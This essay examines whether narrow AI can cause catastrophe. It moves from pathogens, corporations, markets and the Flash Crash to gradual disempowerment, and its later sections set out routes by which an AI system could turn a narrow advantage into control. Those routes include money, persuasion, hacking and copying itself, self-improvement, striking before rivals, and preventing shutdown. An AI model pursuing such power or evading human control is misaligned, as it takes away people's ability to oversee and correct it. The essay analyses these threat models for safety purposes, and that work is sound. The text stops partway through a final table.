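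The chytrid fungus infects many amphibian species. *Biodiversity is decimated by the cascading effects of the amphibian-killing chytrid fungus* reports that 1,375 of the 2,525 species sampled included at least one infected animal. A disease confined to one species spreads less easily as that species gets rarer, which protects the host from extinction. The chytrid fungus can instead persist in hardy species and keep infecting fragile ones, however few of those remain.

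The pathogen was catastrophic for the species it wiped out, although its competence is extremely narrow. Even if the true number is well below 90, one extinction is enough to show that such an organism can inflict a final defeat. Boudry's "rarely" still holds, since 90 species are about 1% of the more than 8,400 amphibian species that scientists have described. The comparison with humans is weakest at the third question, because people can move to a clean laboratory or organise a quarantine, which frogs cannot do. People also keep some threatened amphibians alive in captivity.

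### Mirror bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* about mirror bacteria, which are hypothetical organisms. Many of the molecules of life could exist in two mirror-image forms, left-handed and right-handed, and all known life uses the same form for each of the main kinds. Mirror bacteria would use the opposite forms. The scientists argued that the immune systems of people, animals and plants might largely fail to recognise such bacteria, and that natural predators might be unable to control them. If so, the bacteria might spread through the environment and infect many species at once. The group included people who had been interested in creating mirror life, and it recommended that nobody do so unless strong new evidence shows it to be safe.

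Later meetings of scientists and policymakers largely supported that recommendation. The main disagreement has been about where research should stop. Some researchers consider the worst scenarios speculative, or fear that broad restrictions would hold back work on individual mirror-image molecules, which can't reproduce and may be useful as medicines.

If the warning is right, mirror bacteria would cause a catastrophe without general competence, since they would be no better at strategy than ordinary bacteria. They would combine the worst features of the earlier cases. Like the fungus, they would not need human hosts to survive, and like smallpox in the Americas, they would meet defences that had never encountered anything similar. Nobody has observed mirror bacteria, so this prediction deserves less confidence than the evidence from frogs. But waiting for better evidence would make little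 sense if the harm might be irreversible. People also have an unusual advantage here, because they can choose not to create the bacteria.

### Do cleverer species eliminate the others?

One version of the second species argument holds that because humans have driven less intelligent species extinct, a more intelligent AI would do the same to humans. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, reply that superior intelligence has not been the key factor in extinctions. Their main example is the Late Devonian period, when the spread of plants changed the atmosphere and is thought to have helped cause the loss of three-quarters of all species, many of them probably more intelligent than plants.

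They add that when one species destroys another, it does so by competing for resources, by hunting and over-consumption, or by altering the climate or habitat. They argue that AI does none of these things at present. People supply its electricity and chips, it cannot physically hunt anyone, and people control its effect on the climate. To do without people, an AI would first need automated mines, power stations, chip factories and shipping, and each step towards these would give people a chance to intervene.

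The reply is right to reject the word "naturally", because the cleverer species does not always win. Plants and fungi have both destroyed animals. But this also means that a system less intelligent than people might still destroy them. Richards and colleagues accept this and see a real danger in putting an AI of limited intelligence in charge of nuclear weapons. They mention the doomsday machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, which only follows a fixed rule.

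Intelligence can still help a species win. Boudry treats the extinction of large mammals in the late Pleistocene as the exception to his rule about predators, and attributes it to humans, a uniquely intelligent and technologically skilled opponent. Humans did not have to be stronger than mammoths, because they could move the contest to an environment of spears and planned hunts.

The frog case also shows a gap in the three routes, which don't obviously include disease, and makes the argument from dependence less reassuring. Richards and colleagues expect a superintelligence to preserve humanity because it would need people to maintain it. The fungus needs amphibians too, but it does not need any particular species of frog. Similarly, an AI that needed engineers to run its power stations would have a reason to keep some engineers, but that need would not give it a reason to keep everyone else.

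The checkpoints are the strongest part of the case. Unlike a virus, a data centre needs a supply chain, and people can see it being built. It is less clear whether they would use the checkpoints, since each step towards automation may make money for the people who take it.

### Savants and the number of people who could end civilisation

Sotos draws a different lesson from biology. He separates a central system, which makes decisions, from the peripheral systems through which it affects the world, such as weapons, laboratories and words. An asteroid does damage with no intelligence. Joseph Stalin was not superintelligent, but he killed a million people in two years through the Soviet security apparatus. Sotos remarks that Stalin could not have done so in Switzerland with the same brain.

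He uses the word "savant" for software that far exceeds people, but only in a narrow domain. He argues that a hostile person with savant software for biology could do much of what people fear from a superintelligence, and could do it sooner. A superintelligence would by definition have to be excellent at biology, so software that excels at biology alone should come first.

The field has moved in the direction he expected. Ozkan (2026), in *Scientists use AI to design new viruses for the first time*, reports that researchers used two AI models trained on genomes to design viruses that infect bacteria. Of nearly 300 designs, 16 worked. The models can't hold a conversation or plan an attack, and the researchers had to make and test every design. The viruses don't infect people and may lead to useful treatments.

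Sotos then estimates how long civilisation might last. Suppose that *N* people are able to end it, and that each has a probability *P* of doing so in any year. One person refrains for a year with probability 1 − *P*. If they all act independently, civilisation survives *y* years with probability (1 − *P*) to the power of *Ny*. Setting this equal to one half and solving for *y* gives the median lifespan:

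$$y = \frac{\ln 0.5}{N \ln (1-P)}$$

With 3,000 people and a one-in-a-million chance each, the median time is 231 years. With 30,000 people, it is 23 years. Adding a superintelligence as dangerous as one of these people shortens the median by only 28 days in the first case and by less than seven hours in the second. Sotos therefore calls superintelligence a secondary concern.

The calculation is correct, but the conclusion depends heavily on what goes into it. Sotos also considers a machine with a 5% chance of ending civilisation each year, which he says is equivalent to 50,000 extra people. He answers that a world with 50,000 such people is likelier, and closer, than software that wants to kill everyone. But if the machine did appear alongside his original 3,000 people, the median would fall from 231 years to about 13:

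| People able to end civilisation | Yearly chance for each person | Machine with a 5% yearly chance? | Median lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in a million | No | 231 years |
| 3,000 | 1 in a million | Yes | 13 years |
| 180,000 | 1 in a million | No | 3.9 years |
| 180,000 | 1 in a million | Yes | 3.0 years |
| 3,000 | 1 in a billion | No | 231,000 years |

The machine is a minor addition only in a world that people are already likely to destroy within a few years.

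Nobody has measured *P*, and the result is almost exactly inversely proportional to it. Sotos thinks that one in a million is probably too low. But his figure of 180,000 people comes from counting authors who published at least five papers involving genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. If that many people had each posed a one-in-a-million risk every year, civilisation would have had only about a 14% chance of surviving the eleven years after 2015. Its survival is evidence that at least one of the numbers is too high, but only mild evidence, because nobody would be left to do this calculation if it had not survived.

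It is also doubtful that the attempts are independent. One new technique could make thousands of people more dangerous at once, and one good vaccine could defeat many separate attempts. The formula includes the number of people who could start a catastrophe, but not how hard they would fight to keep it going. A superintelligence might respond to each defence with a new attack, which a lone biologist would find difficult once imprisoned.

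Sotos partly answers this last objection by arguing that a new superintelligence could not instantly produce physical supplies that don't exist, so limiting dangerous tools would help against it too. Limiting such tools is good advice whichever danger comes first, and it doesn't depend on his estimate of *P*.

### Does knowing how mean being able to?

The count of 180,000 also assumes that people with the relevant knowledge can use it. In Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, warns that releasing a deadly agent takes more than putting genetic material into cells and hoping for a virus. According to the same article, working out why a delicate experiment failed takes skills that can't be learned from a textbook.

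AI might provide some of that skill. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices biology problems to solve on a computer. Novices with access to language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four sets of tasks with expert scores. The models alone often did better than the novices using them.

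*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) made the comparison in a real laboratory. It randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading language models of mid-2025, with the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests turned off. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on tasks that imitate parts of producing a virus.

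Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Chance easily explains a difference that small. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

AI may still have made a difference in the trial. People with AI did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues combined the evidence from all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes both a modest hindrance and a large benefit. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success on the core tasks.

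Informed forecasters overestimated both how well the novices would do and how much AI would help them. Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records and 47 experts in biosecurity or virology for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. According to Hong and colleagues, forecasters expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group to complete the core tasks.

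A later reanalysis by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, gives a less comforting explanation for the failures. It draws on the participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks. In one task, 56 people in the AI group seemed to have completed a planning step that needed only a computer, but only 29 of them began the practical work with a plan that could have succeeded. The flaws in the other plans often came from bad advice the models had given. Twelve of the 29 finished the task, so the success rate at the practical part may have been as high as 41%, rather than the 21% (12 of 56) that the original count implied.

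This matters because bad advice is easier to fix than poor manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held the novices back. But they reanalysed the old trial, and no randomised laboratory trial with 2026 models seems to have appeared yet. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* adds that nobody knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's effects in the real world. Hong and colleagues left out equipping a laboratory and obtaining materials, which would make a real attempt harder. But they tested novices, and someone with years of training might get much more out of the same software.

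The evidence suggests that a novice using a mid-2025 model could do only limited harm. It is also a reason to doubt that everyone with the right knowledge could end civilisation, although it is weak evidence about the trained biologists in Sotos's count. A skilled and hostile group with better software could cause a catastrophe even if that software lacked general competence, and nobody has a reliable estimate of how likely this is. The biology software would still not be an AGI threat, because it would not resist being switched off, though switching it off would not stop a virus that someone had already released.

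## A worked case: markets and corporations

An oil company can drill wells that no person could drill alone, and it may keep drilling when many people want it to stop. It can also hire lawyers to defend its interests, which a virus cannot do. Some people conclude that humanity has lived well enough for centuries with superhuman intelligences that have their own goals. If they are right, either AI is less alarming than it looks or companies are more alarming than they look.

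### Which skills count

At the end of 2012, Sebastian Benthall and Luke Muehlhauser argued about this on LessWrong. Muehlhauser ran the Singularity Institute, which studied the dangers of advanced AI, and Benthall was new to the forum. Benthall defined an organisation as a group of people who coordinate, together with the computers they use. He argued that many organisations are already smarter than any person, that some have goals unlike human ones, and that they spend money to become smarter.

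Muehlhauser had told him in an earlier conversation that organisations aren't superhuman intelligences, by which he meant agents at least as good as humans at just about every skill humans use to achieve their goals, including social manipulation and composing music. Some organisations are better than the median person at digging oil wells, but none is better at everything. He added that organisations rely on human brains, which have to fit inside skulls, while an AI could be the size of a warehouse.

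Benthall answered that only the skills relevant to an entity's goals should count. Being unable to write a song doesn't make a mining company worse at mining. He also pointed out that many companies already do part of their thinking in data centers.

Muehlhauser's list of skills is too long for judging danger, and Benthall's may be too short. A company that wants only to pump oil needs to be good at law once somebody sues it, and good at public relations after an oil spill. Which skills are relevant therefore depends partly on its opponents. But they can't defeat it by composing better music, so its failure at music doesn't protect anyone.

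One commenter argued that a specialised AI could be bad at music, empathy and even chemistry and still be a serious threat, because destroying things is usually easier than creating them. The commenter thought speed might be the greatest advantage in combat, and speed comes easily to machines. This is a good argument that catastrophe doesn't require generality, but it doesn't show that such a system could keep winning after people changed the kind of fight they were in.

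Benthall also suggested that a general intelligence might make itself narrow. If maintaining skills takes resources, a rational system would discard any that its goals don't require, and he asked whether it would then stop being a problem. Another commenter replied that generality is the ability to learn skills, not a collection of them. The chess computer Deep Blue could never have learned the flute, whereas people can, even though their distant ancestors had no flutes. Benthall answered that an organisation hires a flautist if it needs one.

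Discarding a skill makes a system safer only if the system can't regain the skill in time. A system with determined opponents would have reason to keep its ability to learn, since it can't know in advance which skills they will force it to use. As Benthall says, a system can hire people who have a skill instead of learning it, but those people can refuse the job.

### What a company adds to its staff

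The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three kinds of superintelligence: one that thinks faster than people, one that combines many minds, and one that thinks better than people. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* places corporations closest to the second kind, although Bostrom reserves the term "collective superintelligence" for systems much more powerful than any existing human group.

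Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, has examined how much companies gain by combining people's abilities. To keep the comparison simple, he assumes that the companies don't use AI. Companies do best when they can divide up the work. An engine designer, an expert in aerodynamics and a structural engineer can together design a rocket that none of them could design alone. This makes the company competent in more fields than any one person, but not better at engines than its best engine designer.

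Some tasks, such as thinking of a strategy, are hard to divide. A company can still ask everyone for an idea and use the best one. In Miles's toy model, the quality of one person's idea follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, so about two-thirds of ideas score between 80 and 120. If *F*(*x*) is the chance that one person's idea scores below *x*, and *n* people think independently, the chance that all their ideas score below *x* is

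$$F(x)^n$$

This gives the average quality of the best idea for a team of any size:

| People | Average quality of the best idea |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 111 |
| 10 | 131 |
| 100 | 150 |
| 1,000 | 165 |
| 8 billion | 228 |

Miles quotes lower figures from a simulation, about 125 for a hundred people and 135 for a thousand, which would fit a standard deviation of about 11. With either standard deviation, the gains shrink quickly as people are added. In the table, the first 99 extra people add 50 points and the next 900 add 15.

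Real companies do worse than this because colleagues read the same reports and make the same mistakes. If the correlation between their ideas is 0.5, the best of a thousand ideas averages 146 instead of 165. Somebody in charge also has to recognise the best idea. In 2016, AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that a commentator took for a mistake but that helped it win the game. Miles thinks a company playing Go would almost certainly have rejected that move if an employee had suggested it.

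Companies are also slow to react. An insurer may answer ten thousand letters a day and still take three weeks to answer any one of them. Miles considers this slowness a big reason governments can control companies. One of Benthall's commenters attributed the slowness to communication, estimating that speech and reading carry at most 60 bits of information a second, while the optic nerve carries about 10 million.

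Another commenter cited research by Luis Bettencourt and Geoffrey West on more than 23,000 listed companies, which found that profit per employee falls as companies grow. But organisation has advantages too. A third commenter observed that the staff of a fast-food restaurant probably couldn't work out how to run one from scratch, but they reliably produce an acceptable burger by following instructions from headquarters.

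Expecting the same limits in AI would be unwise. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* notes that a fence can stop people from spreading but is unlikely to stop software, and that designers can't easily separate a person's mind into modules, which limits what they can build out of people.

### Accurate prices and bad decisions

Markets combine people differently, through prices. Arbital uses them as its main example of a system that is efficient relative to people, meaning that nobody can predict its errors in advance. Anyone who claims they can reliably predict 10% moves in the shares of large American companies a month ahead is almost certainly wrong. Prices sometimes turn out to have been badly mistaken, but people can't reliably predict when they will be corrected, or in which direction.

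This success is narrow. Nobody knows how to spend a hundred million dollars to set up a market that will design a nuclear power station at least as good as the best design a person could suggest. Share prices can indicate which of two engineering firms investors expect to do better, but neither firm can learn from them how to build a reactor.

Corporations choose strategies, and outsiders can often see that they have chosen badly. According to Arbital, a company's share price often rises as soon as it fires its chief executive or abandons some other mistake that many investors had recognised for years. Economic theory doesn't predict that companies will avoid such mistakes, and most don't even use internal markets to forecast the results of their decisions. Arbital concludes that corporations are not superintelligences.

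An accurate market can leave such an obvious mistake uncorrected. Suppose a bad chief executive makes a company worth €900 million instead of €1 billion. The shares trade at €900 million in total, which is the right price as long as the chief executive stays. An investor with 1% of the shares would gain €1 million if the chief executive were replaced, but a campaign to do that might cost €5 million. The investor therefore does nothing, and the company stays badly run even though its shares are priced correctly.

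The critic who objected that a system can be dangerous without being efficient accepts that corporations may not be superintelligent in Bostrom's sense, but still thinks it makes sense to ask how to align an organisation's goals with human values, and that a good answer might help with AI. The critic also thinks people reason better about AI when they picture an idealised corporation rather than an idealised human, though neither picture is very good. However, the critic considers the AI problem much more important than the corporate one.

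The defence of the Arbital position is that efficiency distinguishes the superintelligences that matter from much weaker things, such as corporations, that people are tempted to treat as equally worrying. Efficiency does matter, because opponents can exploit a company's visible mistakes, which makes it less dangerous than a company that makes none. But a chemical company whose shareholders criticise its strategy can still poison a river, and everyone downstream needs protection from it.

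### If the argument is right, why are companies not fatal?

Katja Grace tests the case for existential risk from AI by applying it to corporations. Corporations pursue goals, at least roughly, and those goals differ from human goals, since a company may profit from things that make people worse off. They also seek power and can do far more than any individual. If those facts were enough to make disaster likely with AI, they should be enough with corporations too. Most people think corporations cause problems, some of them serious, but don't expect them to end human control, so the argument seems to prove too much.

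A company's employees have conflicting interests, and more so as the company grows. Some will refuse to do terrible things or will tell a journalist, so a large plan is hard to keep secret. A thousand copies of one AI system might share a goal, and none of them might be willing to expose the plan.

Grace rightly answers that anyone who relies on these differences should include them in the argument. An argument that mentions only goals and superior ability leaves out why people can usually restrain companies, so readers can't judge whether AI lacks that restraint. The replies are still good reasons to think AI could be worse, provided that copies of a system would cooperate, which is an assumption about future systems.

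Some corporations have also been harder to control than a supermarket. The English East India Company began as a trading business. In 1765 it gained the right to collect taxes in Bengal, and by the early nineteenth century it had an army of roughly 200,000 men. The British government took over its territories in 1858. People's ability to control a company depends a great deal on who they are. A person in London could appeal to Parliament, but a farmer in Bengal had no such protection.

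### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. The staffs of two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, reconstructed the events in a report that September. Investors were already nervous about government debt in Europe, and the main share indices were down about 4% when they fell another 5 to 6% in a few minutes. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was about 9% below the previous day's close.

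The fall centred on the E-Mini, a futures contract that lets traders bet on the S&P 500 index of large American companies. All the times are in the afternoon in New York:

- *2:32.* An investment firm starts a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aims to account for 9% of the trading in the previous minute and ignores both the price and the time the sale takes.
- *2:41.* High-speed trading firms, which had been buying, start to sell. Over the next few minutes they pass contracts rapidly back and forth among themselves.
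- *2:45:13.* In the next 14 seconds, these firms trade more than 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their combined holdings. The price falls 1.7%.
- *2:45:28.* An automatic safeguard at the exchange stops trading in the contract for five seconds.
- *2:45:33.* Trading resumes. The price steadies and soon starts to rise.

The selling program set its pace by trading volume, which can rise without any new buyers. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, its target for the next was 900. If high-speed firms then doubled the volume by passing the same contracts around, its target would rise to 1,800. The program finished the sale in about 20 minutes, while a sale of similar size earlier that year had taken more than five hours.

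The pause interrupted this process. Some of the selling pressure eased and more buyers appeared. It is hard to prove that the pause caused the recovery, because we can't rerun the afternoon without it. But there is some evidence that it did, since the recovery didn't depend on the big seller leaving. The selling program had sold only about 35,000 contracts by 2:45 and sold the other 40,000 while prices were recovering.

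Five years later, American authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to wire fraud and to placing such orders. The official report therefore probably gave an incomplete account of the causes, but his role doesn't change what happened when trading stopped.

No human trader could have traded faster than the machines in those 14 seconds, and nobody had to, because a rule written by people made everyone wait, which removed the advantage of speed. Five seconds is too little time for people to agree on a response, so the rule worked only because the exchange had installed it before the emergency.

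The safeguard covered only one contract, and the trouble in individual companies' shares got worse after it took effect. Many firms switched off their trading systems to find out what was happening, which left few buyers. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. By 3:00 most prices had returned to sensible levels, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices. They could do this because people controlled the records of who owned what, a second advantage over the machines, but an infection can't be undone by changing a record.

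Stopping the market can also go wrong. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that suspended trading after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The rule closed the market twice in its first four days, the second time within half an hour of opening, after which the regulator abandoned it. Many observers thought investors had hurried to sell before a halt could stop them. The Flash Crash is good evidence that changing the rules can defeat a fast system, but not that every change will work.

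### When institutions no longer need people

Traders, clerks, customers and regulators all took part in ending the Flash Crash, and the market could not have operated for long without them. The same dependence restrains companies, which is the premise missing from the argument that Grace criticises. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues ask what would happen if AI removed it. Their argument doesn't need a machine that rebels, or even one that wants power. It goes roughly as follows:

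1. The economy, the state and culture serve people partly because people control them deliberately, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy. They also serve people because they can't function without them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers.
2. AI gradually becomes a cheaper or better substitute for people in these roles.
3. Competition encourages organisations to make the substitution. A firm that insists on human managers may lose business to one that doesn't, and a country that restricts AI may fear falling behind its rivals.
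4. As institutions need people less, they have less reason to serve them. A strike by people whose work nobody needs achieves nothing.
5. Deliberate control weakens too. AI-run businesses can spend their wealth on political influence, laws can then favour those businesses, and a culture that machines increasingly produce can make the change seem normal.
6. Eventually people may have too little influence left to reverse the process, even if nearly everyone dislikes the result.

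The fourth step is the most important, as a small example shows. Suppose a government raises €80 of every €100 from taxes on wages. If all its workers stop work, it loses most of its income, so it has to listen to them. If AI companies later provide €90 of every €100, the same strike costs the government at most €10. The workers may still have a vote, but they can no longer use a strike to make the government respect it.

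Countries that live on oil revenue are a partial precedent, because their governments can fund themselves without taxing citizens heavily. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth tends to hinder democracy. Ten years later, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over long periods and found no general tendency for oil to make them more authoritarian. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Losing its dependence on taxpayers may make a government less responsive, but good institutions can survive the change, so the precedent supports a weaker claim than the argument needs. Even an oil state needs people to work as police, nurses and engineers, whereas Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with a world in which states might not.

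One objection is that people can keep power without working. Pensioners and shareholders already live on what they own, and people who owned the AI systems could live on the profits. This would help a great deal if ownership were widespread and secure. But a person owns shares only as long as a court will enforce the claim, and courts are part of the state whose loyalty is in question. Pensioners also have votes, and many have working children. Nobody has seen how well property rights hold up when almost none of the owners are needed for anything.

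Critics can also ask why people would let this happen if their AI systems were obedient. Each person could have an excellent adviser that warned them years in advance and helped them organise. This is probably the best reason for optimism.

Such warnings help only if the people who receive them can act on them together. An obedient system at a shipping company does what the company wants, and the company may want to replace its crews before a competitor does. Climate change is a discouraging comparison, since good warnings came decades before adequate action. But obedient AI might make agreements easier to negotiate and check, which would weaken the third step.

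People may also remain necessary for longer than the argument suggests. Customers may prefer human nurses and teachers, and the law may require a human judge. A few protected occupations wouldn't give everyone else much bargaining power, but they would slow the process down and give people who want to change the rules more time to do it.

The evidence from 2026 bears mostly on the second step. The mixed results from METR and OpenAI suggest that machines are taking over parts of jobs quickly and unevenly. None of this evidence shows that companies or governments have begun to neglect people because they need them less, which is what the fourth step predicts.

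Measuring dependence directly would give better evidence. Researchers could track how much of a government's revenue comes from wages, and how many of a company's large decisions go ahead without a person's approval. A hospital or a bank could switch off its AI systems for a day and see what still works. If the results got worse every year, that would be a warning even if every system had followed its instructions exactly.

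### The verdicts

Existing markets do limited harm by the definition used here, although that harm can be terrible. They beat almost any individual investor at predicting short-term prices, but their competence is narrow, and people can close them. The New York Stock Exchange shut for more than four months in 1914, after the First World War began, and for four trading days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Closing every market that supplies food would be harder, but governments have replaced markets with rationing in wartime. Some damage, such as deaths in a famine, can't be undone, but so far societies have been able to change the rules afterwards.

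Corporations are more general than markets because they can hire people who learn. In most cases they still do limited harm, because those people can resign, testify or stop work, and a government can break the company up. The East India Company shows that this depends on a government able and willing to act on behalf of the people being harmed.

The danger from markets run largely by AI depends on what people can still do without them. If people can close such a market for a month and keep hospitals, power stations and food deliveries going, the harm will probably be limited, though crashes may be faster and stranger. If they can't, they would be unable to leave an environment in which AI systems beat them, and a lasting loss of control there could be a catastrophe even if each trading or purchasing system is narrow.

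An AI-run economy would become an AGI threat only if it could also defeat each new attempt to regain control, for example by finding other suppliers when people cut one off and winning the lawsuits that followed. A network of specialists might be able to do this without any one member being generally intelligent. Competition could produce this ability without malice, by rewarding whichever systems kept working when people tried to stop them. No market in 2026 is known to have this ability, and human staff, human courts and human-controlled electricity all stand in its way. Kulveit and colleagues warn that people might remove those obstacles one at a time, because each removal saves somebody money.

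## Testing whether a narrow advantage can become a broad one

People may remove the obstacles to an AI taking control one at a time, but a system might also overcome them by itself, and it would not have to win everywhere at first. A man who is good only at poker can win enough money to hire a lawyer, a bodyguard and an accountant, and after that his opponents gain little by taking him to court. This kind of conversion is the best reply to the argument that people can always move the contest to an environment where the system loses, because the system may no longer be weak there by the time they move it.

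A narrow advantage does not automatically become a broad one. A poker player can use his winnings to make up for his lack of legal skill only if several conditions hold. The winnings must be worth something outside the casino. A chess engine's rating points can't buy anything, and the fall of the Aztecs did nothing to protect smallpox from a later vaccine. Someone must also have the legal skill the player lacks and be willing to provide it. He must be able to recognize that he has a legal problem and tell a good lawyer from a bad one. He must also do all this before the casino bans him.

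### Four routes

Carlsmith lists many ways an AI system might gain power over people, partly to show that a system can seek power without getting it. Four of these ways matter most for turning a narrow advantage into a broad one.

The poker player could gain a broader advantage by using money to buy labour. Suppose a trading program starts with $10,000 and earns 10% a month. If it kept up that rate, it would have about $3 million after five years and $927 million after ten. It could then pay people to do whatever it can't do, including people willing to break the law, and a shell company might hide who employed them. But such returns usually don't last. A strategy that profits from small pricing mistakes runs out of mistakes, and large orders move the price against whoever places them. The money also may not belong to the system. Grace expects that AI systems will generally not receive wages,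 since they don't need pay as a reason to work, and that their earnings will go to their owners.

Persuasion can gain allies who have the money, votes or keys that a system lacks. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, cite the Holocaust as an example of how much words can do, attributing it in large part to one man's influential language at a time of geopolitical unrest. The same speeches might have failed in a calmer country. Allies can also change their minds, and opponents can warn them about the system. Grace imagines a world full of very persuasive AI systems that stay weak mainly because everyone knows what they want.

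A system that can break into computers could steal money, information and computing power, and the extra computing power would let it run faster or run more copies of itself. How much it can steal depends on the defences at the time, which other AI systems may be helping to run. Computing power is also in demand, so its owners have reason to notice theft. But Carlsmith points out that a system might be very hard to remove once it had copied itself onto an unknown number of machines. He also expects automated factories, vehicles and power grids to be easier for a system to control than ones that need human workers. As people automate more of them, a system could control more with a stolen password.

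AI research is the most direct route from a narrow advantage to a broad one, because the system produces the missing ability itself instead of relying on someone else's. According to *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's guide to part of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), a system with strong research skills might build its own social skills. It would need computing power, data, and trial and error, some of which can't be sped up because it depends on the outside world. For example, a system that is learning to negotiate has to wait for people to answer. If training the original system took enormous resources, training a better one may take even more.

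Success by one route can also help with another. A participant in *Superintelligence 8* suggested that a system with lots of money and roughly human social skills could get human researchers to improve it, and that it could get the money by hacking or running a business. The rich system would still need ordinary social skills, and a system that is brilliant at inventing would still need "some basic ability to navigate the economy". So turning a narrow advantage into a broad one probably takes one outstanding ability and several adequate ones. Adequate is a much lower standard than superhuman, but most specialised systems, such as protein-folding programs, don't meet it outside their specialty.

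People might willingly give a system the abilities it lacks. In *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, Sotala (2018) suggests that developers might deliberately free a system or put it in charge of a company because they want to keep up with competitors, trust the system, or believe that confining it is wrong. Criminals might free one for their own purposes, and someone close to death might take the risk because they have little to lose. A system could even be in control while officially confined, because few managers will risk their jobs by overruling an AI adviser that has never been wrong.

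Another participant in the reading group worried about a system that outperforms everyone only at finance or war but works inside a hedge fund or a national army. The fund or army already has staff, lawyers and legal standing, so the system itself has to do very little to turn its narrow advantage into a broad one. The threat may come from whoever owns the system, as with the savant software that worried Sotos.

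### How much breadth the danger requires

Several well-known accounts of the danger either don't require general intelligence at the start or require less of it.

Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in "virtually all domains of interest". But he also names six "cognitive superpowers" that would help a system take control: improving intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. A system could use some of these to gain the others, so it could start with a few narrow skills and become broad later. Benthall (2015) observes in *Don't Fear the Reaper* that, by the logic of an "intelligence explosion", a rapidly accelerating increase in intelligence, a system needs superiority only in the domains that concern improving intelligence.

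Sotala argues that a system with only the abilities it needed to take over the world would not be superintelligent, but would be just as dangerous. He calls such abilities crucial capabilities, and concentrates on biological warfare, cyberwarfare and social manipulation. In the full chapter, *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, he says they could emerge at any point from near-term narrow AI to superintelligence. How good a system has to be depends on the defences it faces. Sometimes it needn't be better than a person, since a human with authority over a nuclear arsenal could already start a world war.

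Sotala also distinguishes two levels of advantage. A *decisive strategic advantage*, Bostrom's term, is enough to achieve complete world domination. A *major strategic advantage* is enough to pose a catastrophic risk to society, which Sotala defines as serious global damage and at least ten million deaths. Smallpox killed many more people than that in the twentieth century, so a disaster at Sotala's lower threshold could still count as limited harm in the sense used here, if people stopped it and recovered. He warns that they might not, because a world in turmoil would be worse at handling the next dangerous system.

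Sotala argues that a clever system might do better to act before its advantage is decisive, because a rival could act first. Suppose a system has a 10% chance of taking control if it acts now and a 60% chance if it prepares for another year, but there is a 90% chance that a rival will act in the meantime and ruin its plans. Waiting then gives it only a 6% chance (0.1 × 0.6). Its chances are better if it acts now, although the attempt will probably fail and may kill a great many people.

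Critics often object that takeover stories depend on too many details. Sotala replies that the paths are alternatives, and any one of them would be enough. If there were four independent paths, each with a 10% chance of ending in disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 34% (1 − 0.9⁴). This is a good answer to someone who refutes only one story, but the paths are probably not independent. A reliable way to switch systems off would block most of them at once, and without one, several might become possible together.

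Critch and Krueger define the danger by a system's effects, not by how many things it can do. They call an AI system *prepotent* if deploying it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, and no group of humans could stop or reverse the change, even if everyone suddenly agreed to try. This excludes systems that people could stop but don't, because they can't agree or would lose money, so much of what Kulveit and colleagues fear would fall outside the definition until very late.

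Critch and Krueger suggest three abilities that might each be enough for a system to pose an AGI threat. It could copy itself and consume resources too quickly for people to intervene. It could manipulate nations into giving up control of their resources. Or it could be "technologically autonomous", able to outdo the combined efforts of the world's top scientists, engineers and industry professionals. Technological autonomy is broad, since it covers most of science and industry, but fast copying can be extremely narrow. Critch and Krueger compare it to a virus that kills a much more intelligent host by solving one specific problem, how to overcome the immune system.

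Carlsmith requires three things of a system, all at once. It must outperform the best humans at some set of tasks that give real power today, such as science, engineering, hacking, persuasion, or military and political strategy. It must make plans and carry them out in pursuit of objectives. And it must understand how gaining and keeping power would help it, well enough to predict about as reliably as a person what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to prevent a shutdown. AlphaGo doesn't meet the third requirement because it plans only about a Go board. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request does not qualify either, unless it uses such plans to pursue objectives of its own.

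| Account | Where the system must excel | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | A few narrow skills at first, nearly everything later | Skills that can produce the missing ones |
| Sotala, major advantage | One crucial capability may be enough | Defences too weak to prevent a catastrophe |
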